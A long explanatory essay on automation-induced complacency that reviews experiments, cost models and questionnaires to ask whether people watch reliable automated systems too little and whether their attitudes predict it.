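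Some people keep relying on a poor aid. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, suggest that people often accept flawed automation because it saves mental effort for other tasks. In their own experiment, participants sorted shapes into near-circles and ellipses with advice from an on-screen character. One character was right 82% of the time and another 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Participants could have ignored the advice, but they responded more slowly with the 50% character than with no advice at all, so apparently they could not ignore it completely.

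Others overcorrect for unreliable automation. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Wickens and others gave people controlling simulated drones an alarm that missed 40% of events. These participants were plainly not complacent, since they knew the alarm was poor and watched the task it covered more closely than people without an alarm did, but they still performed worse on it.

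Persistent reliance on bad automation is hard to explain under a simple version of the system account, in which people track a machine's performance and match their checking to it. It is easier to explain if people stop collecting evidence once they settle into a routine, because a poor record can then no longer affect them. But an attitude they already held would have the same result. The students who overlooked 40% of the failures of a machine that was wrong three times in four may have decided early on to leave it alone, or arrived believing that machines can be left alone.

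### Different people, same machine

The system account is weakest at explaining why people who monitor identical systems differ. Luck could explain many of the zero scores in the 1993 experiment, but the 2009 experiment is a better test because its worst automation left so much for people to catch.

Students with that automation caught an average of 59% of failures, with a standard deviation of 34 points. If there were 16 faults in each ten-minute block, as in the original task, the automation failed on 12 of them. If every student had the same 59% chance of catching each failure, their scores for a block would have a standard deviation of √(0.59 × 0.41 / 12), or about 14 points. Luck would then account for only about a sixth of the variance, and less if the published standard deviation describes averages over several blocks. Some participants in every condition caught no failures for at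 least one whole block.

The machine's record was the same for everyone in the group, so it cannot explain the remaining differences. An inability to read the gauges probably doesn't explain them either, because all the students had passed a practice test. Averages hide this variation, and data cleaning can too. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants for failing to engage with the task, because on difficult shapes these four had followed the more reliable character's wrong advice more than half the time. They may not have been trying, but someone who trusted the character completely would have produced the same results.

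The spread could also arise without differences in prior attitudes. People who use identical machines can have different experiences of them, because they learn nothing from a failure they miss. Two students might start out equally attentive. One happens to glance at the gauges during the first failure, learns that the automation can't be left alone, and keeps checking. The other happens to be looking at the fuel tanks, sees no sign of trouble, and checks a little less, which makes the next failure easier to miss. After half an hour, they could differ widely in how often they check, even though only chance determined which of them saw the first failure.

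Experimenters could test this by controlling who notices the first failure, for example by pointing it out to a random half of the participants. If early experience causes the spread, those participants should later catch many more failures than the rest, and differences within each half should shrink. If attitudes cause it, differences within each half should stay wide, and questionnaires completed before the session should predict them.

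## Whether watching a reliable system less is a mistake

Both accounts assume that people who miss failures were watching too little. In 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that experiments had not shown this. Operators with several jobs have to look away from the automation to do the others, so they may miss a failure however well they divide their time. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than an ideal operator would have.

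Moray and Inagaki also warned that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an aviation consultancy's article on the term's use in accident investigations. The Royal Majesty's autopilot, which did not respond to the GPS receiver's warning flag, is a fair example of such design.

They reserved "complacent" for operators who check less often than is ideal. Operators who check more often are "sceptical", and those who check at the right rate are "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered. Scepticism is also a mistake, because it takes time from other tasks. But sceptical operators catch more failures than eutactic ones, so a researcher who looks only at detection rates will rate the sceptical operators as better monitors.

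Moray and Inagaki used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to find the ideal rate. If a signal contains no frequencies above *W* cycles per second, 2*W* samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. A pointer whose fastest swing takes 20 seconds therefore needs a look every ten seconds. Several instruments together can require more looking than anyone can manage. Three displays that each need a one-second look every two seconds would require three seconds of looking every two seconds, so even a perfect operator would miss things.

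The theorem is a limited guide to monitoring. It applies to signals that vary smoothly, but many failures are sudden. It also assumes that each look gives only a single exact reading, but someone who can see how fast a pointer is moving may need to look only half as often. Most importantly, it ignores the time and effort a look takes, how much harm a failure does and how often the automation fails, so an operator who followed it would watch a gauge just as often under excellent automation as under poor automation.

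### Weighing the cost of a check

An ideal rate can instead be based on costs. Suppose that each check costs *c*, that failures arrive at random at a rate of *f* per minute, and that a failure costs *k* for every minute it goes unnoticed. An operator who checks every *T* minutes pays *c*/*T* per minute for checking. Failures begin on average halfway between checks and so last *T*/2 minutes before the operator finds them, which adds *fkT*/2 per minute. The total, *c*/*T* + *fkT*/2, is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when

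*T* = √(2*c*/(*fk*)).

Let *c* be 1 and *k* be 50. If the system fails once every 100 minutes, the best interval between checks is 2 minutes. If it fails once every 10,000 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes. The ideal operator of the second system finds a failure 10 minutes late on average, when the loss from it equals the loss from 500 checks. Checking that system every 2 minutes would produce about five times as much total loss in the long run, but an investigator who knew only about the one failure might well call the operator complacent.

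Because of the square root, a system that fails a hundredth as often justifies only a tenth as many checks. An operator who cut back in proportion to the failure rate would check the second system every 200 minutes, which also raises the total cost to about five times the minimum. But checking half or twice as often as the ideal raises the total cost by only 25%, so the model gives little reason to criticise an operator who checks slightly less often than the ideal.

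By the same formula, the officers of the Royal Majesty checked their GPS far too rarely. Suppose that a GPS receiver fails silently once in three and a half years, and that comparing it with the second receiver takes a dollar's worth of an officer's time. Spreading the $7 million loss evenly over the 34 hours the error went unnoticed gives about $206,000 an hour. The best interval between comparisons is then 33 minutes, or just under two hours if a comparison costs ten dollars. These inputs are crude, since the size of the loss is known only in hindsight and a position error does no damage in deep water. But the ratio of the cost of a comparison to the hourly loss would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 4,000 for 34 hours to be the best interval. Even very reliable equipment needs regular checking when checks are cheap and a failure would be disastrous.

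But operators seldom know *f* and have to estimate it. If a system has worked on *n* independent occasions without failing, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A short run of successes is therefore weak evidence of reliability, though people often act on it. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 in which track workers near Doncaster walked back from lunch beside a line with trains running. They had walked that way earlier without incident and assumed they could do so again.

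Someone using a system for the first time has no record of its performance, so they may base their estimate of *f* on their general attitude toward automation. A favourable attitude is then a mistake only if it makes that estimate too low. Operators can also estimate the risk correctly but tolerate more of it than their employer would. In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarises, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed describing such behaviour in terms of how people perceive and tolerate risk, rather than calling it complacency.

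### A model in which reliability makes no difference

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, also quantified the losses from how people divide their attention. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and found that the automation's reliability did not change the best way to sample the displays.

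This seems to contradict the square-root formula, but the rules of the standard laboratory task are enough to produce such a result. In that task a fault disappears after ten seconds whether or not anyone has noticed it. A missed failure therefore costs a fixed amount, *M*, instead of an amount that grows with time. If *w* is the ten-second window, looking once every *w* catches every failure, and looking more often gains nothing. Looking less often, at intervals of *T*, catches a share *w*/*T* of them, and the total cost per minute is

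*c*/*T* + *fM*(1 − *w*/*T*).

This cost is linear in the rate of looking, 1/*T*, so the best policy is either to look every ten seconds or not to look at all. Automation that misses 2 faults in ten minutes is worth watching if a missed failure is worse than 30 looks, and automation that misses 7 is worth watching if a missed failure is worse than about 9. If a missed failure is worse than 30 looks, an ideal operator therefore watches both systems equally often.

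Whether watching a reliable system less is a mistake depends partly on whether harm builds up until someone notices the failure or is complete after a fixed time. A ship drifting off course is closer to the first case, at least once it nears shallow water. In the laboratory task, the harm is complete after a fixed time, so the task is a poor test of whether people should watch reliable equipment less.

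Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to published data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive" way, but they became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency having caused the poor monitoring. It does count against the idea that people steadily slacken as they come to trust a machine. But people can improve and still check too little, and a premature commitment formed in the first few minutes could produce an inefficient start. The model also removes one of the main defences of watching reliable systems less, because if the best sampling strategy does not depend on reliability, high reliability is no reason to look less often.

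### Measuring the checking itself

Several researchers have responded to Moray and Inagaki's criticism by recording how people monitor as well as what they miss. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a test of experienced air traffic controllers using an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but they detected one particular conflict better with no aid than with an imperfect one. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

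This suggests the misses were not just bad luck, but it compares controllers with one another rather than with an ideal operator. Those who caught the conflict may have been sceptical in Moray and Inagaki's sense, and those who missed it may have divided their attention well.

Other eye-tracking evidence makes looking less seem fairly sensible. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey report that students with the two most reliable alarms, which were right 87.5% and 93.75% of the time, put their reliability at only 80% and 87%. Overrating the alarms therefore cannot explain why these students looked relatively little at the gauges. The share of faults that students caught when the alarm did not announce them fell from 75% with the least reliable alarm to 51% with the most reliable, but the differences were not statistically significant.

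The strongest evidence that people check too little comes from experiments that define beforehand how much checking is needed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, named the fault and recommended a remedy. The students could see the underlying readings only by clicking on them, and each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer recorded every check. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings were needed to verify it, and scored the students on the share of those readings they opened.

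The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half of them also saw the aid miss two faults in training. In the test, these students opened 19 readings a minute while the aid was reporting no fault, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had seen it fail in training did not notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. By the second missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the students who had only been warned had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in training.

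Experiencing missed alarms did not make the students check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of all students accepted a false diagnosis at the end. Here the amount of checking did predict who would make this error. Those who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who accepted it.

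In a similar experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to false diagnoses in training instead. Participants who had never seen a false diagnosis later checked the aid's diagnoses less thoroughly than those who had. But seeing false diagnoses did not make people look at the system more while the aid was reporting no fault. People seem to learn which function of a machine can fail, rather than simply becoming more suspicious of the whole machine.

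One result from the missed-alarm experiment supports Moray and Inagaki. The students who overlooked the first missed alarm had not checked significantly less than those who noticed it. The researchers had data from only 23 people, so they could easily have failed to detect a difference. Still, missing a failure was a poor guide to how much a student had been checking.

### Looking without seeing

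Counting checks can also make people seem more careful than they are. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used the same kind of simulation and Moray and Inagaki's term "eutactic" for its standard. The researchers gave 42 engineering students one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they carried out, and had 14 more work without an aid. The researchers also separated the readings that were necessary to verify a diagnosis from those that were merely useful.

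Over two hours with the aids, the students opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues described this as optimisation, since it saved effort without harming the diagnosis. The students skipped more of the necessary steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of them when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. In these harder cases, students with the most automated aid skipped the most steps, mainly the interventions.

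After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment, the aid gave a false one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, although 13 of the 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Only 7 of those 18 students had skipped necessary checks, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Students who spotted the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted the false diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the second group had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, they stopped the simulation as soon as participants had decided whether to accept a false diagnosis and asked what they had seen. The results pointed to three sources of error: incomplete checking, discounting evidence that contradicted the aid,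 and looking at that evidence without taking it in.

Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman had found something similar in 1997. They superimposed the automated task on the display that participants were already using for a manual task, which should have made it almost effortless to look at. Participants still missed failures, so the effort of moving their eyes cannot explain these misses. However, the two tasks still competed for attention.

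The 11 students opened enough readings to count as eutactic, but they had not verified the diagnosis in any useful sense. The same is true of the Royal Majesty's officers, who plotted the ship's GPS position every hour. A check should therefore count only if the person takes in what it shows, and researchers cannot establish that from eye movements or mouse clicks alone.

### Whether full verification is the right standard

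Opening every reading that bears on a diagnosis is the right standard only if checking takes no time or effort. Skipping a relevant reading that cannot change the diagnosis is hardly complacent. Bahner and colleagues counted all the relevant readings and found that students opened 60% of them. When Manzey and colleagues counted only the necessary readings, the figure was about 93.5%. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the definition does not explain the whole gap.

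Even the checks needed to verify a diagnosis may not be worth making. In the 2012 experiment, a wrong repair order wasted roughly a minute, and the aid was wrong about one fault in 19, so accepting every diagnosis unchecked would have wasted about three seconds per fault. The students with aids took 21 to 29 seconds to issue a correct repair order and probably spent much of that time checking, which was too much if only time mattered. On a real spacecraft, a wrong repair might endanger the crew, and full verification would be worthwhile if a wrong repair were more than 19 times as bad as having to check one diagnosis.

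The students also had instructions to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so those who skipped checks disobeyed, even if skipping them saved time. Researchers who find skipped checks have therefore shown that people broke a rule, but they still need to show that following it was worth the effort.

However, the demands of other tasks cannot excuse everyone who checks infrequently. In the 1993 experiment, people with constantly poor automation had at least as much reason to check, at every moment, as people whose automation varied in reliability. The variable group monitored far better without doing measurably worse on its manual tasks, so it is hard to argue that the group with constantly poor automation checked as often as it should have.

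## How well questionnaires predict monitoring

If attitudes explain why some people check the same machine less than others do, a questionnaire completed beforehand should predict who will check less. Researchers have compared questionnaire scores with what people say they would do, whether they use the automation, and whether they check it, but only the last of these is monitoring.

### What people say they would do

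In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the CPRS, which had questions on video recorders and library card catalogues but little about monitoring. They paid online workers 50 cents each to answer 60 questions and kept 475 of the 500 sets of answers after removing careless and extreme ones.

The researchers first tested whether the CPRS had the structure that Singh and colleagues had found in 139 students. They could obtain only 12 of the 16 scored statements. They tested a model with the four original complacency factors and one with a single factor, because many researchers use only the total score. Neither model fitted well. The four-factor model scored .71 and the single-factor model .76 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90. Answers within each of the reliance, trust and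 safety factors were barely consistent, with alphas between .34 and .39, whereas Singh's team had reported .85 to .95. The missing statements, the small original sample and changes in technology may all have contributed to the difference.

The new questionnaire, the AICP-R, has ten statements that name no particular technology. Several ask respondents to imagine being busy, since complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once. Five statements formed a scale called Alleviating Workload, about handing work to automation, and the other five formed a scale called Monitoring, about watching it. Scores on the two scales correlated at only .14, so people who readily hand work to a machine are hardly more likely than others to think it needs no watching. The CPRS correlated at .54 with Alleviating Workload but only .05 with Monitoring, so it seems to measure attitudes toward using automation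 rather than toward checking it.

Merritt and colleagues then asked how often respondents would check an automated system in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a full passenger jet on autopilot. Respondents had to imagine that they were very busy, and they answered on a scale from "never" to "constantly".

| Scale | What a high scorer tends to believe | Correlation with intended checking |
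|---|---|---|
| AICP-R Monitoring | Constantly watching automation is a waste of time | −.38 |
| High expectations of automation | Automated systems always make accurate decisions | −.25 |
| Propensity to trust machines | Machines deserve trust until they give a reason for doubt | −.15 |
| CPRS | Automatic landing and similar systems have made flying safer | −.08 |
| AICP-R Alleviating Workload | Busy people should delegate tasks to automation | −.07 |

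People who scored high on the Monitoring scale said they would watch less. The scale's items show that a high scorer thinks watching is unnecessary, but Merritt and colleagues at one point describe high scorers as less complacent. They also call the outcome "hypothetical complacency", although a high score on it means more checking. These descriptions make the direction of the main result easy to misread. The −.42 reported as a correlation in the abstract is a regression coefficient.

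With 475 respondents, the correlations are fairly precise. The 95% interval for the CPRS runs from about −.17 to +.01, so the CPRS is at best a weak predictor even of intentions. Inconsistent answers do not explain the weak correlation. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' alphas (.74 and .82) estimates what it would be if both measures were perfectly consistent, and the result is only −.10.

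The Monitoring scale predicts better partly because its statements are nearly the same as the outcome questions. One statement is about being likely to watch automation carefully for errors even with a lot to do, and the outcome questions are about how often people would watch when busy. Respondents answered both in one sitting. Even after the same correction for inconsistency, the correlation is only about −.48, so general statements about watching automation account for less than a quarter of the variation in how closely people say they would watch particular machines.

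Participants in the study answered questions about monitoring but did not monitor anything. Merritt and colleagues noted that people become more averse to risk when the consequences are real, so someone who answers "seldom" on a website might check constantly in a real cockpit. Others may overestimate how much they would check once other tasks compete for their attention. The researchers recommended testing the Monitoring scale against eye tracking or the time people take to notice a failure, and including the CPRS for comparison. Without such a test, a score on the scale is best treated as a measure of how much someone intends to monitor.

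### Whether people use the automation

Merritt and colleagues suggested that Alleviating Workload might predict whether people switch an automated system on. A study of military pilots gives some reason to doubt this, although it used a different questionnaire. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on propensity to trust automation, then did four five-minute trials on an army version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used.

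Automation was available for all four tasks in each trial. The aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. Those with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in this system. But neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted prompts.

The task mattered much more. Over 68 trials, aviators switched on automation unprompted in 59 for fuel management and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for watching gauges. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

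Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but 17 people are too few to show that there is no relationship. With so few, a correlation between a general attitude and behaviour has to exceed about .48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The link between general trust and trust in the system was only just significant (*p* = .047).

System reliability was no better a predictor in this study. The aviators used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough. Five minutes with each may also have been too short for the aviators to learn the difference.

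In a medical screening task, Hass (2019, *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*) also found that participants' personal characteristics predicted how much they said they trusted automation, but did not significantly predict whether they used it.

Even if questionnaire scores had strongly predicted how much the aviators used the automation, that would not have shown that the scores predicted complacency. Keeping the automation on improved the aviators' performance but did not reduce their reported workload. Ranes and colleagues think workload may have stayed the same because the aviators kept monitoring the automation. If so, the heaviest users may also have monitored it carefully. The researchers recorded eye movements, which could help test this, but did not include them in the analysis.

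### Whether people check it

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability, adding an eye tracker and trust ratings. Their paper appeared in the conference proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, edited by Vincenzi (2004). Six people worked in each of four conditions: constant high reliability, constant low reliability, and two schedules that alternated between those levels. Participants rated their trust in the automation on a ten-point scale after each of four half-hour sessions.

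People whose automation was constantly highly reliable caught fewer failures than any other group and went longer between looks at the gauges. Unlike in the 1993 study, people with constantly poor automation did about as well as those whose automation varied. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as a reason not to call the worst monitors complacent, since those people apparently did not trust the automation too much. But by the researchers' own calculation, the comparison of trust ratings had a statistical power of only .3, so it would probably have missed a real difference.

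Their other results suggest that trust does matter. Higher trust went with catching fewer failures (*r* = −.39) and with longer gaps between looks (*r* = .34). But to reach the significance levels they report, the researchers must have counted each person's repeated ratings separately. Those ratings are not independent, and with only 24 independent scores neither correlation would be significant.

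It is also unclear whether trust caused participants to check less. They gave their ratings after each session, and those who seldom checked would have seen few failures. Checking infrequently could therefore have led to high trust, even if everyone had started with the same attitude.

Comparing different levels of reliability can't by itself show whether trust affects monitoring. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. As the system's reliability rose, trust increased and monitoring got worse, but reliability could have caused both changes independently. To separate the effect of trust from that of reliability, researchers need to compare people who trust the same system to different degrees.

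Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, supports the attitude account more directly. It reports two studies in which people who expressed more trust and confidence, and who said they used automation more often, monitored worse overall. One would expect this if people bring habits from other machines to a new one.

Other evidence that frequent use leads to favourable attitudes is thin. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley gave 99 undergraduates an updated CPRS and asked how often they used various technologies. For each of six questions about use, Radley compared heavier and lighter users on four subscales. Only two of the 24 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Among the army aviators, how often they said they used automation predicted neither their trust in the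 system nor their use of it.

### A direct contest between attitude and reliability

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested complacency potential and automation reliability in the same people. In each of two experiments, they divided 40 students at the median CPRS score and gave them automation that failed on either 10% or 35% of gauge faults. The students also managed fuel tanks and did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. They dropped four students from each experiment for not doing the tasks adequately, leaving 36 in each.

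In the first experiment, a system switched the tracking task's mode for half the students according to electrical activity in their brains. In the second, half the students could automate the task for ten seconds by pressing a key. The remaining students in both experiments received a schedule of switches copied from another participant.

CPRS score had no significant effect on how many automation failures students caught in either experiment. Reliability had no significant effect in the first experiment but did in the second, where students caught 79.6% of failures with the more reliable automation and 90.9% with the less reliable.

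The second experiment compared attitude and reliability on fairly equal terms, because each factor divided the same 36 people into two groups. Reliability made a difference of close to one standard deviation, which is about the smallest effect that a comparison of two groups of 18 has an 80% chance of detecting. An effect of attitude half as large could easily have been missed. Students also caught most of the failures in every condition, which limited how much the groups could differ.

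In the first experiment, CPRS scores did predict how well students could recall instrument readings. The researchers had surrounded the main tasks with extra instruments, blanked the screen after each trial, and asked for the current readings on five of them. High scorers got about 55% right, compared with 73% for low scorers, which is some evidence that high scorers kept less track of what was going on. But the difference largely disappeared among students whose own brain activity controlled the switching, and the second experiment found no significant difference. Recalling the readings also depends on memory and attention, and Prinzel's earlier work had linked high CPRS scores to absent-mindedness.

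In the second experiment, high scorers also managed the fuel tanks worse than low scorers when the gauge automation was less reliable. Like the high scorers' poor tracking in Prinzel's 2001 study, this result does not suggest that they neglected the gauges in favour of manual work.

### Why a general attitude predicts a specific act poorly

Ajzen and Fishbein argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act well only when the two match in action, target, context and time. For example, someone's opinion of environmental protection is a poor predictor of whether they will recycle a particular bottle on Tuesday. The CPRS matches the laboratory task badly on all four. People answering it give their opinions of cash machines and aircraft, and researchers use the answers to predict whether they will glance at an engine gauge during a few seconds of a busy session.

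The results from Merritt and colleagues fit this explanation. People's intentions to check were weakly related to scales about how useful or trustworthy machines are, and most strongly related to the scale about watching them.

A general attitude should do better at predicting someone's average behaviour over many machines, because circumstances peculiar to each one tend to cancel out. Suppose that an attitude correlates at .15 with checking any one machine, and that how much people check one machine correlates at .15 with how much they check another. The attitude's correlation with average checking over *k* machines is then

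.15√*k* / √(1 + .15(*k* − 1)),

which rises to .34 for 20 machines. Experiments that use a single engine monitor cannot reveal this, however long they last. Merritt and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested the assumption that complacency potential extends across technologies. Some people might watch every machine too little, while others neglect only certain kinds.

This defence of general attitudes has limited practical use. An airline wants to know which pilots will monitor its autopilot, and a tendency that appears only when behaviour is averaged over 20 machines does little to predict that.

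Correlations also shrink when an attitude works through intermediate steps. If a general attitude affects checking only by changing trust in the particular system, its correlation with checking is the product of the correlations at each step. The test statistic from the aviator study implies a correlation of about .49 between general trust and trust in the system. Bagheri and Jamieson found a correlation of −.39 between trust in the system and detection. Multiplying the two gives −.19, which is only a rough guide to the size of effect to expect because both figures are uncertain and come from different tasks.

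A study would need about 215 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −.19. The experiments by Singh, by Prinzel and colleagues, and by Bailey and colleagues that compared CPRS scores with missed failures had between 24 and 40 participants, so their mixed results are unsurprising even if the attitude account is right. Even with 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about .31 in size to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a true correlation of −.19 by more than half. If the true correlation is −.19, attitudes account for less than 4% of the variation in who misses failures.

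### Faults in the questionnaire and faults in the theory

Some of the poor predictions are clearly due to flaws in the CPRS. Its statements are dated, its factors did not replicate in a larger sample, and few of its items are about checking. Other attitudes may therefore predict monitoring even if CPRS scores do not.

Even a better questionnaire gives the original theory little support. The scale for propensity to trust machines has none of these faults. It names no outdated devices, its statements fit a single factor well, and its alpha was .89. Its scores still correlated at only −.15 with what people said they would do, and people who trusted machines were only slightly more likely to believe that watching them is unnecessary (r = .16).

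A narrower theory, that monitoring depends on whether people believe automation needs watching, is more plausible. But if people say they seldom watch automation closely and then seldom do, their answers describe the behaviour without explaining it. People who see little value in constant watching may also be right, and the scale cannot distinguish those who have correctly judged how much checking is worthwhile from those who are complacent.

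Supporters of the attitude account can also argue that attitudes matter only in certain circumstances. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Merritt and colleagues add that clear rules about how to behave can override individual differences, and laboratory participants usually have clear instructions. Weak average correlations would then conceal stronger ones in particular settings. Prinzel's 2001 study pointed to one such setting, in which the automation's reliability is constant and people have competing manual tasks. Bailey and colleagues' students worked under both conditions, and their CPRS scores still did not predict who would miss failures.

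## The conditions under which attitudes matter

Attitudes may matter only in some circumstances, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review proposed a model that partly specifies them. The model combines the attitude account with the system account. Work on the CPRS had used "complacency potential" to mean a tendency that a person brings to every machine. The model narrows the term to a person's tendency to be inattentive toward one particular system, which can change as they use that system.

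### Two feedback loops

A person's potential for complacency depends on their attitudes toward technology, self-confidence and personality, on the system's reliability, consistency and share of the work, and on the workload and competing tasks in the situation. When the potential is high, the person looks at the automated task less often, or looks without taking in what is there, and so has an incomplete picture of what the system is doing. This has no consequences while the automation works, but when it fails, the person may overlook the failure or follow wrong advice.

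Experience with a system changes a person's potential for complacency. If someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes a little easier. Parasuraman and Manzey called this "learned carelessness". But a person who notices a failure trusts the system less and watches it more closely. General attitudes should therefore matter most before the person has much experience with the system.

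In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how much a single success or failure by an automated aid changes people's trust in it. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then gave them 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen before. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The researchers told participants that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

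A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. One failure therefore cancelled roughly three successes, and trust would have stayed level if the aid had been right about three times in four. With equipment that fails once in a hundred uses, the gains in trust from successes easily outweigh the losses from failures.

Trust also fell less after failures that did no harm. When the participant's first answer was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the wrong answer but by only 3.7 if they kept the right one. Most failures of well-designed equipment do no harm, so people may learn less from them than they should.

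Yang and colleagues' participants got feedback after every trial, but people monitoring automation often do not. A failure that nobody notices can't lower anyone's trust, and the person may even count it as a success. A simple model of learning shows how much difference this can make. Treat a person's prior attitude as if it were experience, made up of *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, the person estimates the system's reliability as

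(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

Suppose a trusting person starts with 19 imaginary successes and 1 failure, and so expects 95% reliability, while a sceptical person starts with 12 successes and 8 failures, and so expects 60%. Both use a system that is right 80% of the time. If they see every outcome, their estimates after 40 uses are 85% and 73%. After 400 uses they are 81% and 79%, so the prior attitude hardly matters by then.

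Suppose that the trusting person checks only one output in ten and assumes that the rest are correct. After 400 uses, they have found 8 of the 80 errors and estimate the reliability at 98%, which is further from the truth than their original guess. The sceptic who checks everything still estimates 79%, but a sceptic whose other work leaves time to check only one output in ten estimates 96%. In this example, the amount of checking determines people's eventual estimates, and an attitude has lasting effects only if it changes how much they check. A heavy workload can also distort their estimates by reducing checking, whatever their attitude.

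The actual model is less definite than this illustration. It gives the direction of each influence but not its strength or speed, so it can fit many results after the fact. Learned carelessness is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Singh, Tiwari and Singh that an hour's experience produced no more complacency than half an hour.

### Early use and later use

In 2008, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen tested the role of time by having 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using it. Their answers seemed to reflect their disposition before use and their experience with the aid afterwards. Disposition still mattered after use, because students with different personalities formed different impressions of identical machines. These impressions predicted trust far better than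 the machine's actual characteristics alone did, partly, no doubt, because asking people how competent a machine seems is close to asking whether they trust it. Merritt and Ilgen measured trust and use of the aid, but not monitoring.

Disposition may matter in early use because people have nothing else to go on. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in a robot, reviews evidence that a general willingness to trust has its strongest effect when other information is scarce. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) describes early trust in automated driving as vague, unstable and quick to change, and says it settles as the driver learns about the system. In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Shirase (2026) induced particular emotions in people before they used an automated aid. The emotions had no significant relationship with trust or reliance, but propensity to trust strongly predicted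 how much people trusted the aid at first.

The effect of a general attitude can outlast the first few minutes. In the picture experiment, Yang and colleagues measured people's propensity to trust beforehand, and it still predicted their trust in the aid after the fortieth trial, as did the aid's reliability. Average trust at that point was 57 with the least reliable aid, 74 with the middle one and 82 with the best. According to the regression, going from 70% to 90% reliability added about 26 points of trust, while going from one standard deviation below the average propensity to one above it added about 12.

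Propensity did not significantly affect how much people changed their ratings after individual successes and failures. Together these results suggest that the gap did not close because people with a high propensity started with higher ratings, which then rose and fell much like everyone else's. But the 40 trials took only about nine minutes in the laboratory, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would last through a month of daily use.

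Attitudes had a shorter-lived effect on reliance. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues asked participants to screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did take advice, people who liked the automation better than the person shifted their reliance toward it in the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance.

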